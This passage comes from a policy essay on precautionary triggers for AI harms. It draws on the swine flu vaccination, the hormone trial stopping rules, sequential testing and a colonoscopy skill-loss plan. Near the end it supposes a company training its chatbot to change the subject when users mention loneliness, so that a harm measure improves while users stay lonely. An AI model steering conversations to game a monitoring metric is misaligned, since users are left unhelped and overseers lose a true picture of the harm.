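| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
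| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, and that fear of them should not prevent warranted precautionary action.

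Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks as real. He objected that they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, a toxic pollutant, he said they had counted the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. He argued that they could have missed false alarms by using criteria like these.

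Cox's criticism is at least partly right. The 28 "real risks" include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration classes as generally safe. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more, because if regulators had acted in all of them and half turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so others could try.

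The 88 cases came mainly from a few books by critics of regulation, not from a list of all precautionary actions, so even a perfect classification would not have shown how often precaution is mistaken. The study does show that those critics were often wrong. The warnings they dismissed as false alarms included those about CFCs, the use of DES to fatten cattle, and the weight-loss treatment that damaged heart valves.

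The definition also excludes alarms that do damage when no regulator acts. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending it. Bendectin is also on the list, as a case where no regulator acted. An AI company might withdraw a useful product because of bad publicity or lawsuits, and its users would lose as much as if a government had banned it.

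Hansen and Tickner add that regulators can quickly discover that they have overreacted. This was possible with swine flu because the flu season was soon over. But as with the reading tutor, banning a chatbot would also prevent people from gathering more evidence about it.

### Swine flu: a false alarm that injured people

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. A committee of experts met in March at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the affair for the government, report in *Sencer Decides* that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Nobody argued for a figure at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended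 vaccinating the entire population, at a cost of about $135 million, and President Ford agreed.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that September that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. If vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, spending $135 million on it was justified when the chance of an epidemic was above about 2%. If it would have prevented only a quarter of the loss, the threshold was 9%. The experts' private estimates fell on both sides of 9%, so in that case the decision depended on which experts were right. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best policy. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted.

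The committee had reasoned differently. One member, Reuel Stallones, later described its logic as a table with four boxes, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and vaccination programme or no programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as a loss. In the villagers' terms, this sets C at zero, so any chance of a pandemic, however small, justifies vaccinating everyone.

In fact C was well above zero. In December, officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by then. There was no sign of the virus spreading, and the pandemic never came. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) put the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. The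 National Academies' *Immunization Safety Review* concluded in 2003 that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults. It gives a death rate for the syndrome of 3–5%, which would mean 12 to 20 deaths. The government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the programme they ran. They argue that the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed its risk if the virus had spread, and that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. The first claim is probably right, and the outcome alone doesn't prove the decision wrong, because anyone who sensibly insures against a 10% risk will usually not need the insurance.

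The better criticism is that officials passed up a chance to wait. Manufacturers had to secure eggs within about two weeks to make enough vaccine, but vaccination could have started later. Russell Alexander, another committee member, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Sencer's staff had already rejected this, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that people could have been vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. That might have been too slow in a pandemic, but none came, so waiting would have spared about 400 people a serious illness.

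In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg also criticise health officials for refusing to estimate how likely a pandemic was. As long as his advisers called a pandemic possible, with a probability "unknown", Ford had no grounds for changing his mind. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. An official who had started with an estimate of 10% could have lowered it in response, but the result was still consistent with saying only that a pandemic was possible.

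Withdrawing a chatbot could hurt people, as the grief over GPT-4o suggests. Some people who lose a chatbot companion may have nobody else to talk to. A regulator who leaves them out of the calculation repeats the mistake in Stallones's table.

### The risks of doing without

Critics of the precautionary principle have made this objection in general terms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict version of the principle forbids every option, because regulating a product and leaving it alone both carry risks. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer largely by trying new things and learning from mistakes, so a society that demands safety in advance may end up less safe. The National Academies warn against assuming that regulators can eliminate a hazard without creating significant new ones.

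AI in breast cancer screening shows how large those risks can be. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, AI software marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The rest had standard screening, with two radiologists and no AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common.

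If a health service suspended the software and the Swedish results held there, screening would miss about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. The effect on women's health is less certain. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Still, a regulator considering a suspension should expect it to delay some women's diagnoses, though nobody could identify those women afterwards.

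Sunstein's objection is strong against any rule that treats suspicion alone as a sufficient reason for a ban, but much weaker against a rule that counts lost benefits in C and against responses in proportion to the evidence. Hansen and Tickner give the example of nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and ham to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban would have exposed people to botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required manufacturers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks this reaction. Within about a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

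A proportionate response isn't always available, and many small burdens can add up to a large one. But there is a good response to the suspicion that radiologists who rely on AI will get worse at reading mammograms without it. Suspending the software would lose 67 detections per 1,000 cancers. Having radiologists read 5% of mammograms without it would lose about three, so this could be justified with much weaker evidence of skill loss. Practising on old mammograms with known results would not directly harm patients. It would take up radiologists' scarce time, but ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the software reduced their reading workload by 44%, so a hospital could use a little of the time saved.

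## Setting triggers and responses in advance

A hospital that has its radiologists read some mammograms without AI must decide what to do if their results get worse. It should decide before it sees any results. Once the figures are in, managers who like the software can call a fall too small to matter, and doctors who dislike it can call any fall too large. Setting a trigger moves that argument to a time when nobody knows which side the figures will favour. A complete trigger has six parts:

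1. the measure, which is what people will count and in whom
2. the threshold that sets off a response
3. the schedule for checking
4. the person or committee who decides
5. the response
6. the condition for lifting the response

### The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial

In the 1990s many American doctors believed that taking hormones after menopause protected women from heart disease. Observational studies had suggested that users had 40% to 50% less heart disease. To test this, the Women's Health Initiative, a research programme funded by the US government, randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. The women were assigned between 1993 and 1998, and the researchers planned to follow them for about 8.5 years.

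An independent board checked the results every six months. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women’s Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, describe how the board's plan came about. Statisticians invented several sets of results that the trial might have produced two-thirds of the way through. For each set, board members chose to stop the trial, continue it or remain undecided. Their answers showed how they weighed one disease against another, and the statisticians wrote rules to match.

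The plan set two conditions for considering a stop because of harm. First, the women on hormones had to do clearly worse on a particular disease, as measured by a Z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. By the tenth check, the boundary was −2.32 for breast cancer, the harm the statisticians most expected. It was stricter, at −3.25, for the seven other diseases, because each gave another chance of a false alarm. Second, a "global index" had to have a Z-score below −1, suggesting overall harm. The index recorded the first serious event each woman suffered, such as a stroke, a hip fracture or cancer. The team had considered weighting these events by severity, but found the weights too hard to determine.

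The first bad results concerned the heart, which the hormones were supposed to protect. By late 1999 the board saw small but consistent increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. None had crossed its stopping boundary, so the trial continued, but the board had participants told about the increases in 2000 and again in 2001. Board members recall in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007) that they deliberated over this unexpected risk for several years.

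At the tenth check, in spring 2002, the Z-score was −3.19 for breast cancer and −1.62 for the global index, so both conditions for a stop were met. The statisticians added two more months of data in case the result was a fluke, and the breast cancer score was still −2.92. On 31 May, when the women had been in the trial for 5.2 years on average, the board recommended stopping it. The director of the government institute that ran the trial was at the meeting and accepted the recommendation. The researchers published the results in July, in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*.

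| Cases per 10,000 women per year | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 |
| Breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |

In the hormone trial, breast cancer rates were similar in the two groups for the first four years, so a three-year trial would have missed the harm. The statisticians had expected a delay and gave early cancers little weight, with the weight rising to full after ten years. If they had weighted every year equally, the Z-score would have been −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. The same approach worked badly for heart disease, because that harm began in the first year, when the weights were close to zero. In 1998 another trial found early heart problems with the same hormones, and the board then asked to see unweighted results as well. Anyone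 monitoring AI users for slow harm should also look at both weighted and unweighted results, because their guess about how long the harm takes to appear may be wrong.

A parallel trial, which gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, shows that a board also needs room for judgement. By late 2003, strokes were close to their boundary but had not crossed it, and the board could not agree on what to do. The institute appointed a second committee, then stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of benefit to the heart.

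Stopping the first trial did not settle the dispute over hormones. The increase in risk for any one woman was small, and the two groups had almost the same death rate. A biostatistician on the trial said the team had decided beforehand that the change in cancer rates "did not have to be that large" to justify stopping (CancerNetwork, *HRT Study Stopped Due to Increased Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer*). This standard was reasonable for healthy volunteers taking a pill to prevent disease, but less relevant to younger women taking hormones for hot flushes, which the trial was not designed to study. Keeping the two trials separate also mattered, because the treatments had different effects. After 20 years, women who had taken the combined pill had more breast cancer but were no more likely to die of it, while those who had taken oestrogen alone had less breast cancer and fewer deaths from it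 (Cancerworld, *20-year WHI follow-up study finds oestrogen selectively protects against breast cancer*). Likewise, a response to harm from one AI product should not automatically extend to every similar one.

### Why repeated checks need stricter boundaries

The boundary for breast cancer was strict because the board looked at the data so often. If the board had checked only once, the plan's error rate for harm would have required a Z-score of only −1.64. Each extra look at accumulating data raises the risk of seeing a striking result by chance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the risk of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at the 5% level every time.

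| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would give a 23% chance. The figure here is lower because each check includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. An AI company that checked a dashboard of users' loneliness every working day for four years would make about 1,000 checks, and would be more likely than not to see a "significant" change even if loneliness had not changed.

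The remedy is to make each test stricter. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson, a British statistician, explained this to doctors. With ten checks, using a 1.07% significance level each time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. He also advised researchers to fix the number and timing of the checks in advance, because the error rate is not fixed if they can add a check whenever the figures look interesting.

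Statisticians have since devised other ways to divide up the 5%. The table shows the significance level that three of these methods require at each of five checks, as given in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

| Method | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |
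| Haybittle–Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The hormone trial used the O'Brien–Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence to stop early and leaves the final test almost as sensitive as if it were the only one. The method suits slow-acting harms because early differences are more likely to be due to chance. It would be dangerous as the only safeguard for a chatbot that might cause suicides in its first month, so a plan should have a separate rule for sudden, severe harm.

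*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample size by only 0.4% to 3.8% in simulated product experiments with one early check.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The hormone board warned participants twice before it recommended stopping. Regulators and AI companies can plan a similar series of steps in which the milder ones need less evidence, as the C/H rule implies.

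| Response | Evidence that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More study | A plausible mechanism, a cluster of complaints or a single correlation | Surveying heavy users of a companion app every six months |
| Warning | Several studies that agree, even if none proves the cause | Telling pupils that practising with a chatbot can lower exam marks |
| Design change | A trial that traces harm to a particular feature | Removing messages that make users feel guilty for leaving |
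| Limits for some users | Good evidence that harm is concentrated in a group the company can identify | Capping daily companion use for under-16s |
| Suspension | Strong, repeated evidence of serious harm that outweighs the benefits and that milder steps have failed to reduce | Withdrawing a tutor after its pupils fall behind for two years running |

A design change can need less evidence than the table suggests if users would hardly miss the feature. For example, a company doesn't need a large trial before removing a message designed to make people feel guilty. Limits that apply only to some users are harder to get right, because many members of any group will be unharmed and some may benefit more than most. Williams and Scurrell propose that AI should not take over skills that a user is still learning, but inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did not get worse after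 using AI. For now, the proposal is more often a reason to test trainees than to keep AI away from them.

Responses can also depend on how a harm is changing. Abraham and colleagues classify AI incidents into six phases and suggest measures for each, ranging from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. The "rapid expansion" phase begins when incidents increase faster than use of the product, so a regulator would need usage figures to use this phase as a trigger.

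### A plan for AI-assisted colonoscopy

Suppose 20 hospitals are about to install software that marks possible adenomas during colonoscopies. Their doctors currently find at least one adenoma in 28% of patients. The hospitals want to know whether the doctors' unaided rate will fall, as it appeared to in Poland, and decide that a fall to 25% would matter. By the 16/d² rule, they need about 3,460 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrives and the same number at each later check. If each hospital does 100 a month without AI, collecting that many takes less than two months.

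Each hospital does 500 colonoscopies a month, so it can do 100 of them without the software by switching it off on one randomly chosen working day a week. The hospitals do this for two months in every six, which together gives 4,000 unaided colonoscopies per check. The standard error of the change from the baseline is then about one percentage point.

| Part of the trigger | The hospitals' choice |
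|---|---|
| Measure | Share of patients in whom a doctor working without AI finds an adenoma, confirmed by a pathologist |
| First threshold | Two points below the baseline at one check |
| Second threshold | Two points below the baseline at two checks in a row |
| Schedule | Every six months for three years |
| Who decides | A committee of outside doctors, a statistician and a patient, none of them paid by the software's maker |
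| Condition for lifting | Less than one point below the baseline at two checks in a row |

If the doctors' skill hasn't changed, the chance of reaching the first threshold is 2.3% at any one check and up to 13% over all six. That risk of a false alarm would be far too high if the threshold triggered a suspension, but it triggers only an investigation, in which the committee looks at whether patients have become younger or healthier and tests doctors on recorded examinations. If skill has fallen by three points, each check has about an 84% chance of reaching the threshold.

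The second threshold has a false alarm risk of about 2% over the three years, so it can trigger a more demanding response. The obvious one is to make doctors work without AI one day a week all year. Whether this is sensible depends on how much the software helps. Suppose doctors using it find adenomas in 33% of patients, and their unaided rate has dropped to 25%. The hospitals do 120,000 colonoscopies a year.

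| Policy | Patients with adenomas found each year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Software always on | 39,600 | – |
| Software off one day a week | 37,680 | −1,920 |
| Software suspended | 30,000 | −9,600 |

Suspending the AI would be a very bad response to skill loss, at least in the short run, because doctors would have to rely on the skill they had lost. Even one day a week without AI seems likely to do more harm than good. If the software broke down for one week a year, the three-point loss of skill would cause doctors to miss adenomas in about 70 patients. Working without AI one day a week to prevent that would cause them to miss adenomas in 1,920 others.

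A better second response is to have doctors practice without denying patients the software's help. Doctors could train on recordings. One day a week, the software could also hide its marks until the doctor had examined each stretch of bowel, then show anything the doctor had missed. Examinations would take longer, but patients would still benefit from the software. Starting this practice at ten randomly chosen hospitals six months before the others would give the committee some evidence about whether it worked.

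The committee should also track the detection rate with AI, for the same reason that the hormone board had a global index. If doctors' attention is slipping, they may also start to miss growths that the software doesn't mark. Each percentage point that the rate fell below 33% would leave about 1,100 more patients a year with undetected adenomas, which would justify much more practice. If the rate fell below the original 28%, the hospitals would be doing worse than before they introduced the software. They should then withdraw it from one hospital at a time, retraining the doctors first.

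The checks also do some harm. Even if doctors' skills were intact, they would miss adenomas in about 400 patients a year because the software was off during test sessions. Many adenomas never become cancer, so this is much less serious than missing 400 cancers, but hospitals should tell patients about the sessions and let them choose another day. Hiding the software's marks only temporarily would avoid most of this harm, though doctors who know a second look is coming may search less carefully. After three years without a significant fall, the hospitals could reasonably check once a year instead of twice.

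### Why hiring resists the same treatment

The colonoscopy plan works because doctors can measure one skill, hospitals can change how they use the software, and practice can probably restore lost skill, but entry-level hiring has none of these advantages.

If a government set a trigger at a 10% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other workers, the trigger would go off immediately, even though AI may be only one of several causes. The American payroll study had already estimated a 13% relative decline by July 2025. The government also couldn't run an equivalent of the test session, because it can't switch off AI across the economy one day a week to see whether firms hire more graduates.

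It is also unclear who would respond. Thousands of employers make separate decisions, and if one AI company withdrew its coding assistant, employers would buy another company's. Even if firms started hiring again, a graduate who failed to find a first job in 2025 would be competing with newer graduates in 2028.

A trigger could still be useful if it led to help that works whatever the cause. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment passes certain levels, and officials don't have to prove why people lost their jobs. Similarly, a government could fund more apprenticeships when young people's employment falls by a set amount, and end the extra funding when employment recovers. If AI turned out not to be the cause, the apprenticeships would still have helped people who needed work. A tax on AI or a ban on automating certain jobs would be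 much harder to justify with the same evidence.

### Existing triggers for AI

The main AI companies have adopted triggers chiefly for catastrophes. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote their equivalent policies mainly for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A gradual rise in loneliness or loss of skill would not normally set off these triggers.

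Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves is still relevant to slow harms because of how the company decided that it had been reached. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, though it had not found that any current model did. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was also considering policy changes to preserve human control. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this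 conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading.

Acting on expected effects makes particular sense for slow-acting harms. If a harm takes six years to appear, a trigger based on observed injuries will go off only after six years of exposure. Governments that restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s acted on a prediction, but chemists had published the reasoning behind it and other scientists could check it. Outsiders can't easily check a company's private forecast, and a company could announce that it had reached a threshold whenever the timing suited it. Forecasts of loneliness or skill loss are also much less precise, so they should normally lead only to mild responses, such as a new study or a slower launch. A company that uses forecasts should publish them with dates so that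 others can later check their accuracy.

International thresholds could apply to every company. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria sort incidents into "escalate" (which calls for international coordination), "alert" (which calls for sharing information or offering support) and "discard". The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

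One of the five was psychological harm from chatbots. No single conversation was serious enough to escalate, but the criteria allow assessors to combine incidents that share a cause. EU rules on computer failures in finance already require firms to do this, whereas California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident". Even after combining the conversations, assessors needed some judgement to reach "escalate". The team acknowledges that the harm was not severe enough in any one category under the scale's numerical definitions. It was moderately serious in several, and the scale had no way to add these together.

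Gomez and colleagues found that a trigger based on a harm's existence doesn't work for harms that never stop, which they call "standing conditions". Chatbots affect some users' mental health every week in many countries, so such a trigger would always be on, and officials would soon ignore it. The team recommends copying banks, which expect some fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would agree on common definitions of each harm, measure it continuously, and then set a level or rate of increase that requires a response. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but that the share had risen between late 2024 and late 2025. If the company had already set a tolerance, it would have known how large a rise required action.

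A trigger based on change can miss harms that build up slowly. Suppose a company must respond if the share of emotionally reliant users rises by more than 5% from one quarter to the next. The share could rise by 5% every quarter and double in under four years without setting off the trigger. Companies should therefore compare every result with the original baseline. They also need a fixed upper limit, because a harm that was already common when measurement began could stay at that level and never count as a change.

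### How triggers fail

People may move a threshold when they are about to reach it. Sometimes they have good reasons, since a plan written before a trial can't anticipate everything. The hormone board changed its plan when it asked for unweighted results, partly because a separate trial had found similar heart problems. It turned down other suggestions, such as redefining the outcomes, because they came mainly from patterns in the trial's own data. A good test of any proposed change is whether it would have seemed right to someone who had not seen the results.

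AI companies revise their policies much more often. Anthropic's website lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so readers can see every change, and frequent revision doesn't show that a policy is getting weaker. But an outsider checking whether the company kept a promise has to work out which version applied at the time. For slow harms, which may take years to measure, a company should apply the original threshold until the study ends, even if it adopts a different one for new products.

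People can also game measures, sometimes without dishonesty. In the colonoscopy plan, doctors score a success for each patient in whom they find at least one adenoma, so a doctor who has found one has less reason to look hard for a second. Doctors might also concentrate harder on test days, which would hide a decline in their ordinary work. The committee could count all the adenomas found and sometimes test doctors on recordings without warning. A chatbot company faces a stronger temptation. If its trigger depends on how many users write about being lonely, the company could train the chatbot to change the subject, and the measure would improve while the users stayed lonely. An independent yearly survey would be harder for the company to manipulate than its own count.

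The last common failure is that nobody has the power to act. The hormone board could only make recommendations, but it made them to an official who could stop the trial that day. An AI company can suspend its product, but competition makes it hard to do so alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus that the company would slow development of its most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort. A company in that position might warn its users once a threshold was reached, but would be unlikely to suspend a popular product while its rivals kept selling theirs.

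Stopping a deployment also affects people outside the plan. A smaller hormone trial in Estonia had finished recruiting only six months before the American results appeared, and *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that the news had a big influence on the trial. If a regulator suspended one AI tutor, schools might abandon trials of safer ones. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the evidence with its decision and stating which products and users the decision covers.

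Customers can sometimes supply the authority that regulators lack. The 20 hospitals could refuse to buy the colonoscopy software unless its maker agreed to the test sessions, gave the committee the usage records and let hospitals cancel without penalty if the committee advised it. They would have the most bargaining power before signing the contract, while their doctors could still manage without the software.
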